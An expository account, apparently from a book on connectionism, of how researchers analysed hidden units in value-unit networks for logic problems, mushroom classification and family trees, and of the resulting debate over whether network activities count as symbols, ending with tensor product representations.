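The valid argument in the first cell is modus ponens: if *p* then *q*; *p*; therefore *q*. The argument next to it infers *p* from *q*, and Bechtel and Abrahamsen classed it as invalid modus ponens. The other two forms with "if" are the invalid and valid versions of modus tollens. Arguments with "or" are alternative syllogisms, and those with "not both" are disjunctive syllogisms.

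To make problems from the 12 forms, they replaced *p* and *q* with two different letters from A to D, which allows 12 ordered pairs, and made each letter positive or negated, which allows four combinations. This gave 12 × 12 × 4 = 576 arguments, 48 of each form.

The network receives an argument as 14 bits. Each of the four statements takes three bits. The first is the sign, which is 1 if the statement is negated, and the other two encode the letter (A is 01, B is 10, C is 11 and D is 00). The connective takes the remaining two bits. For example, "if A then not C; not C; therefore A" becomes 0 01 11 1 11 for the first premise, 1 11 for the second and 0 01 for the conclusion. Two output units give the type of argument, and a third is on if the argument is valid. The correct output for this example is 1 1 0, which means "modus ponens, invalid".

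Bechtel and Abrahamsen's own network had two hidden layers of ten sigmoid units each. After 3,000 passes through a third of the problems, it classified all of those correctly, along with about three quarters of another third that it had not been trained on. They then trained it on both thirds together, and it classified 161 of the remaining 192 problems correctly, or 84 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. They judged this similar to their average students' performance. They did not analyse the hidden units, so they could not say how the network classified the problems.

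### Value units

Berkeley and colleagues used the same problems but replaced the sigmoid units with value units. Their network had 14 input units, a single layer of ten hidden units and three output units. The activity of a value unit follows a bell-shaped curve, a form of the Gaussian function:

activity = e^(−π × (net input − µ)²)

Here µ, which takes the place of the bias, is the net input at which the unit responds most. Activity is 1 when the net input equals µ and falls quickly on both sides. Solving the equation for the distance between the net input and µ gives

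distance = √(−ln(activity) / π)

The unit's activity is therefore 0.82 when its net input is about 0.25 from µ, 0.11 when it is about 0.84 away, and 0.03 when it is about 1.06 away. Its activity is above half the maximum only within a range of net inputs less than 1 wide. A sigmoid unit, by contrast, stays on for every net input above a certain level, so net inputs of 6 and 600 have practically the same effect.

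A single value unit can compute exclusive or because its activation function is Gaussian, whereas a network of sigmoid units needs a hidden layer to do so. Suppose a value unit has µ = 1 and a weight of 1 from each of two inputs. If exactly one input is on, the sum equals µ and the activity is 1. If both or neither are on, the sum differs from µ by 1 and the activity is 0.04.

In the logic problems, the same property makes it easy to compare letters. A unit can have µ = 0, weights of 1 and 2 from the two bits of one letter, and weights of −1 and −2 from the bits of another. If the letters are the same, the positive and negative terms cancel and the activity is 1, whichever letter it is. If they differ, the sum is at least 1 away from zero and the activity is at most 0.04. Recognising modus ponens depends on such comparisons, so value units suit the task, which may partly explain why ten were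 enough.

### From activities to bands

The group's method, banding analysis, examines one hidden unit at a time, unlike the cluster analyses of NETtalk and Elman's networks, which compared whole activation vectors. Berkeley, in *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*, sets it out in five steps:

1. Train a network of value units on the problem.
2. Fix the weights, present every training pattern again and record the activity of each hidden unit.
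3. Plot the activities of each unit on a line from 0 to 1, with one dot for each pattern. Moving the dots up or down at random keeps them from covering one another, so their height means nothing. The result is a jittered density plot.
4. Look for bands, groups of dots with gaps between them.
5. For each band, find the definite features of its patterns.

A definite feature is either a single input bit that has the same value for every pattern in the band, or a pair of bits that are always equal or always opposite. For example, if the first letter of an argument always matches the letter of the conclusion, each of the two bits encoding that first letter equals the corresponding bit of the conclusion's letter.

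The bands appear partly because the inputs are binary. A unit's net input is the sum of the weights from whichever inputs are on, so it can take only a limited number of values. Weights that are near zero or cancel each other reduce that number.

One hidden unit in *Connectionist Representations of Tonal Music* shows this. The network identified types of four-note chord from 12 input units, one for each note of the octave. After training, every second note going up the keyboard had a positive weight to this unit, the other six had negative weights, and µ was almost zero. Suppose for simplicity that every weight was 0.4 or −0.4. A chord with two notes from each set then gives a sum of 0 and an activity of 1. Three notes from one set and one from the other give a sum of 0.8 or −0.8 and an activity of 0.13. Four notes from the same set give a sum of 1.6 or −1.6 and an activity of almost 0. The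 actual weights varied somewhat in size, but the 144 training chords still fell into these three groups: 72 had an activity of 0.99 or more, 48 were between 0.11 and 0.20, and 24 were at zero.

A sigmoid unit with the same weights and no bias would also have bands. There would be five, at about 0.17, 0.31, 0.50, 0.69 and 0.83, because the sigmoid separates positive sums from negative ones. The bell-shaped function therefore isn't strictly necessary for bands, and it probably contributes mainly during training. A value unit can respond fully to many different patterns only if their sums all fall close to µ, which favours weights that cancel exactly. A sigmoid unit responds fully to any large sum, so its weights don't have to match. According to Dawson and Medler, Berkeley and colleagues did not find bands to be typical of ordinary networks with sigmoid units.

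### Hidden units 8 and 3

The clearest bands in the logic network belonged to hidden unit 8.

| Band | Problems | Mean activity | Approximate distance from µ | Connective bits | Connective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 192 | 0.03 | 1.06 | 01 | or |
| B | 192 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 11 | if … then |
| C | 192 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 10 | not both |

Each band contains all the problems with one connective and no others. Berkeley accurately describes the unit as a connective detector, but the unit did not have to derive the connective, because two input bits already encode it. For example, a weight of −0.22 from the first of these bits, 1.09 from the second, almost nothing from the other twelve inputs and a µ of 0.03 would produce the three activities in the table, though other values would work too. Berkeley notes in *Connectionism Reconsidered* that one could know before training that the network would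 have to respond to the connective. The finding is useful mainly as a check that banding analysis recovers a property known to matter.

The label also makes the three bands sound more evenly spaced than they are. The activities for "or" and "if … then" differ by only 0.08, so unless the unit's output weights are large, it mainly helps the output units separate "not both" from the other two.

Most units were harder to label. Hidden unit 3 had a band of 456 problems with activity near 0, one of 12 problems near 0.81 and one of 86 near 0.99. The printed counts total 554, leaving 22 of the 576 problems unaccounted for. The largest band had no definite features. Berkeley and colleagues often found such bands near zero and concluded that they contain the problems that the unit's other bands do not respond to.

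In the band of 12, the connective is "or", the first statement is negated, and the second premise and the conclusion are not. The first letter returns in the conclusion and the second letter in the second premise. Only one kind of argument in the problem set has these features: "not A or B; B; therefore A", an invalid alternative syllogism. There are exactly 12 of these, one for each ordered pair of letters, so the definite features completely identify the members of this band.

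The definite features reported for the band of 86 problems do not distinguish it from the other problems. The only two are that the first letter returns in the conclusion and the second letter returns in the second premise. Half of all the problems, 288, have both features. These include the 86 and the band of 12, which leaves 190 problems that have both features but fall in neither band. Definite features are what the members of a band have in common, and problems outside the band may have them too, so something not on the list must distinguish the 86.

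One reason for such gaps is that the definition covers only single bits and pairs. For example, a band might contain the patterns in which an odd number of three particular bits are on: 100, 010, 001 and 111. Each bit is on in half of them, and any two bits are equal in half of them, so the band has no definite features although an exact rule defines it. Validity is a relation of this kind, because it depends on the connective, the letters and the signs together. A hidden unit that responded only to the 288 valid arguments would detect validity perfectly, but its high band would have no definite features. The lack of definite features therefore doesn't show that a band has no function.

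### One pattern for modus ponens

All 48 valid modus ponens problems, though they differed in letters and signs, produced band B activity in units 2, 7 and 8 and band A activity in the other seven units.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen report that unit 7 had an activity of around 0.54, in its middle band, when the connective was "if … then" or "or". Band B of unit 8 excludes "or". Unit 3 contributes by being inactive, because its higher bands contain only arguments whose second premise repeats the second letter, whereas in modus ponens it repeats the first.

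Berkeley collected the definite features of the ten bands and compared them with the textbook rule.

| Condition | Textbook rule | Network |
|---|---|---|
| The connective is "if … then" | yes | yes |
| The second premise has the first letter of the first premise | yes | yes |
| The conclusion has the second letter of the first premise | yes | yes |
| The first letter has the same sign in both premises | yes | yes |
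| The second letter has the same sign in the first premise and the conclusion | yes | no |

The missing condition distinguishes "if A then B; A; therefore B" from "if A then B; A; therefore not B". A logician needs it, but the network did not, because the problem set contains no arguments of the second kind. Berkeley attributes the omission to this restricted training set and considers the network's rule otherwise almost identical to the logician's.

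The restriction goes beyond this one condition. The table of twelve forms has a cell for every combination of connective and second premise, and each cell contains only one conclusion, so the premises alone determine each argument's type and validity. A network could classify all 576 problems correctly without using the three bits of the conclusion. To identify valid modus ponens, it would need only three of the five conditions: the connective is "if … then", the second premise has the first letter, and that letter has the same sign in both premises.

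This casts doubt on the condition in the network's rule that the conclusion has the second letter. In the problem set, that condition is true whenever the second premise has the first letter. Any band with one of these features therefore has the other, even if the unit receives no input from the conclusion. For the same reason, the two features reported for unit 3's band of 86 amount to one fact. Banding analysis finds properties shared by the patterns in a band, so when two properties always occur together, it can't show which one the unit responds to.

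This would have been easy to check by changing the conclusion's bits to see whether the activities change, or by examining the weights from those three inputs. Another test would be to present "if A then B; A; therefore not B", which the network should call valid modus ponens if its rule describes it correctly. Berkeley describes no such test, so the close match with the textbook rule has been shown only for the training problems.

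In *Connectionism Reconsidered*, Berkeley suggests that the traditional rules of inference may be the only way to determine validity, so a network that succeeds would have to use them, and people might too. That can't be true of these problems, because a procedure that doesn't use the conclusion would also succeed. People asked whether an argument is valid can hardly ignore its conclusion, so a network that did would be a poor model of them even if it scored well.

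### Regularities and stored rules

The word "rule" can mean a regularity in what a system does or an instruction that the system uses. A planet's orbit follows a rule in the first sense only. A conventional logic program has rules in both senses. It stores an expression such as "if *p* then *q*; *p*; therefore *q*", matches it to the premises, substitutes the actual statements for *p* and *q*, and outputs the result.

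Nothing in the logic network corresponds to the stored expression. The list of ten bands is in the analyst's notes, and each output unit performs the same calculation on the ten hidden activities for every type of argument. The network receives the conclusion as part of its input and only classifies the argument, so it does not derive the conclusion.

Still, the pattern is more than a label, because it leads the network to give all 48 problems the same answer despite their different letters and signs. The output depends entirely on the ten hidden activities, which are nearly the same for these problems. The hidden layer has removed differences that don't matter for the task and kept some that do, which is a real form of abstraction. How far it extends is unknown, because the two-bit code has room for only four letters and the training set used them all, so Marcus's question about unfamiliar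 items can't be tested on this network.

Some of the network's other regularities do not appear in logic textbooks. For example, Bechtel and Abrahamsen describe a default rule that classifies an argument as a valid alternative syllogism when it contains "or" and nothing else about it stands out. Logicians would not accept this as a rule of inference, but it works if other units become active for the invalid cases. Such results make it less likely that the analysts simply found the rules they were looking for.

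Bechtel and Abrahamsen accepted that it was somewhat justified to speak of rules in the more interpretable parts of the network. They denied that the implementation was itself symbolic, because most hidden units responded to several properties of the input and most properties affected several units. The connective, for instance, affected eight of the ten. They also suggested that the bands no one could interpret might help the network in ways too subtle for a few simple rules to capture. This is possible, but testing it would require altering the activity in those bands. Members of the Alberta group drew a stronger conclusion in *PDP networks can provide models that are not mere implementations* (1997), arguing that a network whose internal structure looks very classical can still supply a theory of its own.

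### Sigmoid units and mushrooms

Since the bands seemed to depend on value units, Bechtel and Abrahamsen wanted to know how the results related to ordinary networks. Berkeley and a colleague, Gunay, addressed this question in 2004 by applying banding analysis to networks of sigmoid units, and *Connectionist Representations of Tonal Music* cites their work for the point that bands sometimes appear in other types of unit. The section *Observing Hidden Unit Activations* in Gunay's software manual describes density plots of either a unit's activity or its net input. The choice can matter a lot for sigmoid units. Two groups of patterns with net inputs around 6 and around 12 would be far apart in a plot of net input, but would look like one band in a plot of activity because both have activities above 0.99. However, the output units receive only the activity, so a distinction that appears only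 in the net input has almost no effect on the network's answer.

The Alberta group also tried the method on a problem with no textbook rules. Dawson and Medler used 8,124 descriptions of mushrooms from 23 species. Each description listed 21 features, such as odour, gill size and habitat. In 108 passes through the data, a network with four hidden value units learned to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous or doubtful ones without error.

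The network's main rule was again a default. Of the 4,208 edible mushrooms, 4,064 left all four hidden units in their lowest band. Three of the units mostly responded to features of poisonous mushrooms, such as a foul smell, so the network in effect classified a mushroom as edible when it detected no signs of poison. The other 144 edible mushrooms strongly activated unit 2, as did some poisonous ones. Unit 0 distinguished most of these because it responded to certain edible mushrooms, including ones that smell of almond or anise. Three combinations of bands in units 0 and 2 identified the 144, with each combination covering 48 mushrooms. One of unit 2's bands contained both edible and poisonous mushrooms, so the classification of mushrooms in that band depended on unit 0's activation.

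The lists of definite features were much longer than these rules. For one band of unit 2, the list includes free gills, narrow gills, a tapering stalk, a white veil and a single ring, followed by several conditions that link bruising to odour, gill spacing and ring type. Such a list describes the mushrooms in the band better than it describes the unit, because mushrooms of one species share many features whether or not a hidden unit responds to them. Similarly, the letters in the logic problems always occurred in fixed arrangements.

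In 2000, Dawson, Medler and three colleagues reversed the procedure and put a symbolic theory into a network. They first used standard machine-learning methods to build a decision tree, a fixed sequence of questions that sorts the same mushrooms correctly. Then they used a technique called extra output learning, training a network to classify each mushroom and also identify which branch of the tree it belonged to. Carbonaro, who compared networks with and without extra output units on a concept-learning task, explains that the added units restrict what a network can learn and help it to learn faster and generalise better.

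The researchers analysed the bands of the mushroom network and found that its internal structure corresponded exactly to the decision tree. This was a valuable test of the method because, unusually, they knew which symbolic procedure to expect. They also trained a network on the mushrooms without the extra outputs, and analysing its bands revealed a different procedure. The tree had appeared in the first network because the targets contained it, not because the task required it.

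The logic network's targets may have had a similar effect. Two of its three output units encoded the type of argument, so training pushed the network toward the same output for all valid modus ponens problems and, as a result, toward similar hidden activity. A network trained only to answer "valid" or "invalid" might have learned the same 576 problems without forming any pattern specific to modus ponens.

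## Family-tree networks and whether bands are symbols

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a network on the relationships in two families. The targets revealed less about the underlying features than those in the later logic and mushroom problems did. Hinton looked for features of the people, such as their generation, that neither the inputs nor the targets contained. Thirteen years later, two members of the Alberta group trained value units on a larger version of the problem and used the result to dispute Berkeley's view of what hidden units contain.

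### Two families of the same shape

Hinton's two families, one English and one Italian, have the same tree with different names. In the English family, Christopher and Penelope have two children, Arthur and Victoria, and Andrew and Christine have two, James and Jennifer. Victoria marries James, and their children are Colin and Charlotte. Arthur's wife Margaret and Jennifer's husband Charles bring the total to twelve people. Twelve relationship words, from "father" to "niece", give 52 facts about each family, or 104 in all.

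The network takes a person and a relationship as input and should output the relative. Each of the 24 people and each relationship has its own input unit, so all people are equally similar in the input. The person units feed one group of six hidden units and the relationship units feed another. Both groups feed a layer of 12, which feeds a layer of six, which feeds 24 output units, one per person. For "Colin, aunt" the network should turn on the output units for Colin's two aunts, Margaret and Jennifer.

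Hinton trained the network by back-propagation on 100 of the 104 facts, in 1,500 passes. After every weight update, he shrank each weight by 0.2 per cent. Weights that did nothing to reduce the error shrank towards zero, so the size of a remaining weight indicated how useful it was.

The weights are easy to read because only one person unit is on at a time, so the activity of a hidden unit in the first group depends on a single weight and the bias. The weights from the 24 people to those six units therefore contain the network's whole code for people at that stage, which can be read without cluster analysis. Hinton drew them as white and black rectangles, with each English person directly above the Italian counterpart.

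Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Unit 2 encoded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and unit 6 encoded the branch of the family. Most units other than unit 1 did not encode nationality, so Victoria and her Italian counterpart Lucia had similar patterns, and what the network learned about one family could carry over to the other.

None of the six units representing people encoded sex, which surprised Hinton at first. He reasoned that the relationship word already determines the sex of the answer, so the sex of the person in the question is redundant. One of the six relationship units indicated only the sex of the answer. Hinton's failure to find sex among the features of the person units makes the features he did find more credible, because an analyst who was just finding what he expected would have found sex too.

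Hinton suggested that networks use such features to make what he called micro-inferences. For example, a unit in a later layer might become active when the first person is old and the relationship holds between people of the same age, and then help to activate "old" in the code for the answer. The same unit can apply to many facts, including new ones. Hinton didn't want to argue about whether a network really understands what "old" means, and noted that one can list the people for whom the "old" unit is active. On this account, a feature divides the people into two sets, and a good feature divides them in a way that makes the facts easy to express.

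### The held-out facts

Hinton trained the network twice, from different random weights, and tested it each time on the four remaining facts. An answer counted as right if the correct output unit was above 0.5 and all the others were below. The network got all four right in one run and three in the other. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), the short *Nature* report that made the network widely known, mentions only the perfect score.

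With 24 possible answers, getting seven out of eight test questions right is very unlikely to be luck. Simple association would have done badly, because the person in each question had appeared in training with other answers but never with the correct one. In every test, the network also slightly activated the correct person's counterpart in the other family, as one would expect if the two families share a code.

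Still, eight answers are too few to measure how well the network generalises or to show how it reached each one. It might have inferred Victoria's father from Lucia's or from Arthur's. *Developing Microfeatures by Analogy* describes a more systematic test of transfer, in which Hinton's network was trained on all the facts from one domain and only some from a second domain with the same structure. In *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton reported that a different method generalised better on family relationships than any previously published method.

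The network represents Victoria with one pattern when the question is about her and another, in different units, when she is the answer. This matters for the symbol question because a conventional program would use the same symbol in both roles. Hinton defended role-specific patterns as efficient for retrieving facts, but he recognized that they don't indicate that the John in "John hit Mary" is the John in "Mary divorced John". As a remedy, he proposed a single standard pattern for each concept and a mechanism to translate between it and the role-specific patterns, but he did not build this into the network.

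### Six families and six value units

Piercey and Dawson's (1999) *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks* used six families with the same tree and 52 questions per family, for a total of 312. The network had 21 input units, six hidden units and nine output units, and all the hidden and output units were value units.

Nine bits identify a person. Three give the family, one the sex (1 for male), two the generation, and three distinguish people of the same sex and generation. If the English family is family 1, Victoria is 001 0 10 010 and her father Christopher is 001 1 01 001. The other 12 inputs stand for the relationships, and the output identifies the person who is the answer with the same nine-bit code. After 2,734 passes, every output unit was within 0.1 of its target for all 312 questions.

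The code gives the network much of the information that Hinton withheld from his. Family, sex and generation are separate bits in both the inputs and the targets, so finding them in the hidden units is unsurprising. Piercey and Dawson also trained the network on every question and report no test on new ones. Their network is therefore weaker evidence than Hinton's about what a network can discover through training, but it is more useful for studying how hidden units combine, because it has only six, all with clear bands.

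Units 0 and 4 encoded only the family. The other four encoded information about positions in the tree, independent of family, so the network could use that information for all six families.

### Victoria's father

The question "Who is Victoria's father?" puts each of these four units in a particular band. The table gives the number of questions in each band across all six families, the definite features that Piercey and Dawson found, and the people in Victoria's family whom those features allow as answers.

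| Band | Questions | Relative asked for | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1, band A | 156 | anyone except an aunt or uncle | all twelve people |
| Unit 2, band B | 12 | a parent of Victoria | Christopher, Penelope |
| Unit 3, band D | 36 | the husband or wife of Christine or Andrew, or a parent of Victoria or James | Christopher, Penelope, Andrew, Christine |
| Unit 5, band A | 156 | a male relative | the six men |

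The first row excludes nobody, because a man who is someone's uncle may also be someone's husband. Christopher is the only person on all four lists. If the question asks for Victoria's mother instead, units 1, 2 and 3 stay in the same bands and unit 5 moves to band H, which contains questions about the mothers of Victoria and James. Penelope is then the only person on all four lists.

This is an example of coarse coding, in which each unit responds to a broad range of things and precision comes from the overlap between these ranges. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrast distributed codes with the most obvious alternative, using one unit for each thing. Piercey and Dawson compare their result to hyperacuity, a perceptual system's ability to make finer distinctions than any of its individual cells can.

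They write that a band of 156 picks out 156 individuals, but the bands contain questions, and the six families have only 72 members. Their example also uses more units than it needs. Unit 2 narrows the answer to Christopher and Penelope, and unit 5 narrows it to the men, so those two units are enough to identify Christopher. Units 1 and 3 must matter for other questions, such as those that require distinguishing Arthur from James.

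The features look more complicated than they are because the method describes each band by its questions. Several bands are simple when described by their answers. In unit 2, the answer to every question in bands B and C is Christopher or Penelope, and the answer to every question in bands D and E is Andrew or Christine. These four bands contain 72 questions, exactly the number in the whole set with first-generation answers. Band A, for which Piercey and Dawson found no definite features, must therefore contain all the questions with answers in the other two generations.

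Band A of unit 1 probably has a similar explanation. It contains 156 questions, the same as the number of questions whose answers are outside the middle generation. If so, an analysis of the inputs could find only "neither aunt nor uncle", because aunts and uncles are the only relatives in these trees who always belong to the middle generation. Band D of unit 3 is not as simple, because it covers only some of the questions about the first generation, and no obvious property of their answers distinguishes them from the rest.

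### The two family units

Each of unit 0's six bands contains all the questions about one family. Unit 4 has one band each for families 1, 5 and 6, and a fourth band shared by families 2, 3 and 4. Piercey and Dawson argue that even units with such clearly interpretable bands work only in combination. They predict that without unit 0, unit 4 would not produce the correct family for a question about family 5, although one of its bands means "family 5". They report no experiment in which they removed unit 0.

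The bands give some support to the general claim. From A to F, unit 0's bands belong to families 3, 1, 2, 5, 6 and 4. The second bit of the family code is on for families 3, 2 and 6 and off for the others, so it must alternate between on and off from one band to the next. If the letters run from low to high activity, as they do in the logic network, no output value unit could produce this pattern from unit 0 alone. A value unit's response has a single peak, so a steadily rising input can switch it on only once. Unit 0 contains enough information to identify the family, but the output units cannot extract it without input from unit 4.

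The specific prediction is less certain. Without unit 0, the network would have no good way to distinguish families 2, 3 and 4, because they share a band in unit 4. Family 5 has its own band, so whether its code survives depends on the weights. Anyone with the trained network could test this in minutes by removing unit 0.

A successful prediction would show that the code for the family is spread over two units, but the code could still be symbolic. A conventional program that stored the family's name in two memory cells would also fail if one cell were erased.

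### Rival definitions of a symbol

Piercey and Dawson's paper replies to Berkeley, who had argued from the logic network that symbols and subsymbols might differ less than people supposed. His main example was hidden unit 8, the connective detector. He wrote that each of its activations is a subsymbol in Smolensky's sense, but also a symbol under one published definition, because it stands for a particular connective.

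The definition comes from Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon's *Situated Action* (1993). The paper defends the physical symbol system hypothesis, which Simon had proposed with Newell, against researchers who held that people often respond directly to their surroundings, without symbols or plans. Vera and Simon wrote, "We call patterns symbols when they can designate or denote." They added that a system must be able to compare two patterns and behave differently depending on whether they are alike, and that it can use a symbol to access what the symbol stands for. In their view, a neuron's activation can be a symbol as readily as a magnetic field in a computer can.

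One of Vera and Simon's examples was Navlab, a robot vehicle that had driven on a public highway at over 40 miles per hour. In one version, a neural network steered the vehicle. Its builders trained the network on video images of the road paired with a human driver's actions. The network could follow a road but could not decide to turn left to reach a destination, so a separate program with a map took over when the vehicle needed to choose a route. Vera and Simon called the whole vehicle a symbolic system, and in a footnote they wrote, without arguing for it, that they believed the network was one too.

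In *Reconstructing physical symbol systems*, Touretzky and Pomerleau (1994), one of whom helped create the ALVINN network, accused Vera and Simon of forcing it into an "already bulging symbolist tent". They agreed that symbols must stand for something, but according to Berkeley they also required "combinatorial power", the ability of symbols to combine with one another. ALVINN's hidden units do not meet this requirement. Piercey and Dawson quote Touretzky and Pomerleau's description of these units as "tuned filters", each of which responds to a certain kind of image.

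Touretzky thought that networks could have symbols, and his earlier paper with Mark Derthick, *Symbol Structures in Connectionist Networks* (1987), presents two architectures for the purpose. He objected that the broad definition makes the hypothesis empty. In a passage quoted in Wikipedia's *Physical symbol system*, he and Pomerleau point out that if symbols are the same as signals, then symbol systems can obviously be intelligent, "unless one is a dualist or some other sort of mystic". Philip Agre, whose video-game program Vera and Simon had also classed as symbolic, similarly wrote that "just about anything can seem 'symbolic' if you look at it right", as quoted in LibreTexts' *Symbols and Situations*.

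Berkeley knew that his example satisfied one definition but not the other, and he declined to choose between them. He concluded that if the broader definition is better, the difference between symbols and subsymbols may be small. But he ended less cautiously, suggesting that the logic network supports a prima facie case that connectionist networks are symbolic systems.

Piercey and Dawson gave two replies. Dawson had co-authored the logic network work with Berkeley, so neither side questioned the data. They first replied that the logic network is unusual. In most value-unit networks, they wrote, a single band does not stand for anything a classical theory would represent with a symbol, and the kinship network's bands mostly correspond to odd mixtures such as "a spouse of this person or a parent of that one". This reply is the weaker of the two, because some of the mixtures disappear when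 one describes the bands by their answers. "The answer is male" and "the answer is in the first generation" are properties a classical program might well represent.

The second reply was that a theory of symbols must cover the operations that apply to them as well as their content. A classical system joins symbols into strings and takes strings apart. The output units of the kinship network only add up weighted activities, even when the bands have meanings as clear as "family 5". Piercey and Dawson concluded that value units are an excellent example of what Smolensky meant by the subsymbolic level.

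This is a better argument, but addition alone doesn't settle the question. Suppose an output value unit has µ = 2 and a weight of 1 from each of two hidden units. If both are fully active, the sum is 2 and the output is 1. If only one is active, the sum is 1 and the output is 0.04. The unit has computed "and" by adding two numbers. A digital computer's circuits also perform logical operations by means of continuous voltages, and nobody concludes that the computer doesn't process symbols. The computer is distinguished by its ability to build an expression out of parts and then use that expression as part of something else. This ability is closer to Touretzky and Pomerleau's requirement, and to Fodor and Pylyshyn's, than to a contrast between numbers and symbols.

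### Questions for an experiment

Much of the dispute is about what the word "symbol" means. Berkeley, Piercey and Dawson agreed about the activities, the bands and how output units work. Whether to call an activity of 0.82 in one unit a symbol for "not both" depends on the definition one adopts, and further measurement would not settle it. Vera and Simon's definition does not separate ALVINN from a logic program, so it is poorly suited to a debate about how the two differ.

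Combinatorial power, however, can be tested. The kinship network seems to represent the family in units 0 and 4 and the position in the tree in the other four. If these parts are separate, an experimenter should be able to recombine them. The experimenter could enter the question of who Victoria's father is in family 1, replace the activities of units 0 and 4 with those from a question about family 5, and see whether the network outputs Christopher's counterpart in family 5. With 52 questions and 30 ordered pairs of families, there are 1,560 such exchanges. Consistent success would show that the network's parts can combine freely, at least in pairs. Frequent failure would mean that the output depends on details of the activity that the bands leave out.

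A similar exchange could test the account of Victoria's parents. According to Piercey and Dawson, the questions about her father and mother differ only in unit 5's band. If so, replacing unit 5's activity in the father question with its activity in the mother question should change the answer from Christopher to Penelope.

Another test would be to give the network an unused family code. Three bits allow eight codes, and the six families leave 000 and 111 unused. A program with a variable for the family would copy 111 from the question to the answer. Marcus's explanation for failures on new items does not apply here, because each bit was sometimes on and sometimes off during training. If the network instead turned 111 into the code of a familiar family, units 0 and 4 would be better described as a table of six cases than as a variable.

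Even a network that passed all these tests would combine only two parts, a family and a position. It answers one question at a time and cannot internally represent "Victoria's father's wife". Since questions and answers use the same nine-bit code, an experimenter could feed the code for Victoria's father, Christopher, back in with the relationship "wife" and get Penelope, but the experimenter, not the network, would be combining the two steps.

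## Whether the findings supported classical structure

By the mid-1990s, researchers had found clusters of speech sounds and words in hidden-unit activity, extracted small finite-state machines from recurrent networks, and matched bands of activity to parts of logical rules. Few people disputed the measurements, but there was disagreement about whether any of them was evidence of classical structure, in which representations have symbols as parts and processes respond to how the parts are arranged. Some thought the clusters had no bearing on structure. Others thought the networks had a new kind of structure, and still others thought the success of such networks would mean that people have no beliefs.

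### Similarity and constituency

A classicist could accept every cluster tree without changing their view, because the trees show which activation vectors are similar, not whether one representation is part of another. Fodor and Pylyshyn required a constituent to be present whenever the whole expression is, as "girl" is in "John loves the girl".

The clusters do not meet the classical requirement that a complex representation contain its parts. In NETtalk, the average pattern for the *a* of *bat* lies near the pattern for the *a* of *bake*, but neither contains the other. Similarity also holds in both directions, unlike the relation between a sentence and a word it contains. Cluster analysis would find clusters in a conventional program too. If the program stores each word of a three-word sentence as an eight-bit code, two sentences that differ in one word differ in at most eight of their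 24 bits, and the analysis will tend to group them. One would therefore expect trees like NETtalk's and Elman's whether or not a network has classical structure.

Fodor and Pylyshyn had gone further and argued that no network could represent how concepts combine unless it implemented a classical system. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, objected that their reasoning would rule out even the networks that do implement one. They showed that networks with one unit per concept fail, and held that nothing changes if each concept is a pattern over many units. This reasoning applies to every possible network, including those that implement a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Everyone agreed that such networks can represent combinations, so the argument must contain a mistake. Chalmers compared it to the case of someone who claims to prove that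 life cannot arise on any planet and, when reminded of Earth, says she meant any planet except Earth. If nothing in the proof explains why Earth is an exception, other planets may be exceptions too.

He argued that the mistake was generalizing from single units to patterns. If John, loving and the girl each have a fixed unit, "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" activate the same three units. A distributed pattern for John can change with John's role in the sentence, as in Elman's network, where "Mary hit John" and "John hit Mary" lead to different states.

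One can also read Fodor and Pylyshyn as making a claim about all non-classical systems, which would supply the missing exception. Chalmers replied that, on this reading, the argument assumes what it should prove. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* agrees that the original argument fails but maintains that the counterexamples connectionists had offered do not refute its conclusion.

Chalmers's criticism is sound, but it only removes a supposed proof that distributed patterns cannot have structure. Evidence that a particular network's patterns do have structure still has to come from something other than a cluster tree. The classicist position has a different weakness, because few results could count against it. Under the 1988 dilemma, a network that lacks systematicity is inadequate, and one that has it implements a classical architecture. *On being systematically connectionist* reported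 no known case of a major classicist conceding in print that connectionists had explained systematicity in a non-classical way.

### Tensor products and approximate symbols

Smolensky expected symbolic descriptions to be approximately true of networks, and some of the findings fit this view. Elman's vectors for *boy* varied with context but stayed recognisable, and the networks trained on Reber's grammar had several slightly different states where the grammar had one node. But resemblance among patterns does not explain how a network records who loves whom. If the pattern for John is (1, 2) and the pattern for Mary is (3, 1), adding them gives (4, 3) for both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John".

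Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, solved this problem by giving each role a vector of its own. To bind a filler, such as John, to a role, such as agent, one multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. The result is their tensor product, written with the sign ⊗. A whole structure is the sum of its bindings:

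structure = (filler₁ ⊗ role₁) + (filler₂ ⊗ role₂) + …

Let the agent role be (0.6, 0.8) and the patient role (0.8, −0.6). Two numbers times two numbers make four, so the structure needs four units. (The verb would need a third role, omitted here.)

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John ⊗ agent | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Mary ⊗ patient | 2.4 | −1.8 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Sum: John loves Mary | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
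| Sum: Mary loves John | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 | −0.4 |

The two sentences now have different patterns, and each filler can be recovered. To find the agent of the first sentence, one takes the dot product of each pair of units with the agent vector. The first pair gives 3.0 × 0.6 − 1.0 × 0.8 = 1, and the second gives 2.0 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 2. The result is (1, 2), the vector for John. A network can do this with ordinary weighted connections.

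Recovery is exact here because the role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. With only two numbers per role, no third role vector can be at right angles to both. If Sue, with the pattern (−1, 2), takes a third role (1, 0), the same calculation for the agent returns (0.4, 3.2) instead of (1, 2). Smolensky described the representation as saturating gracefully, because errors grow gradually as structures exceed its capacity. Elman's network showed a similar gradual loss as relative clauses accumulated.

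Most earlier connectionist codes for structured data are special cases of tensor product representation. In NETtalk's input, for example, each of the seven window positions is a role and each of the 29 characters is a filler, both represented by vectors with a single nonzero element. Their products give the 203 input units, one for each pairing of position and character. In the general case, both fillers and roles are distributed, and every unit can take part in representing every constituent.

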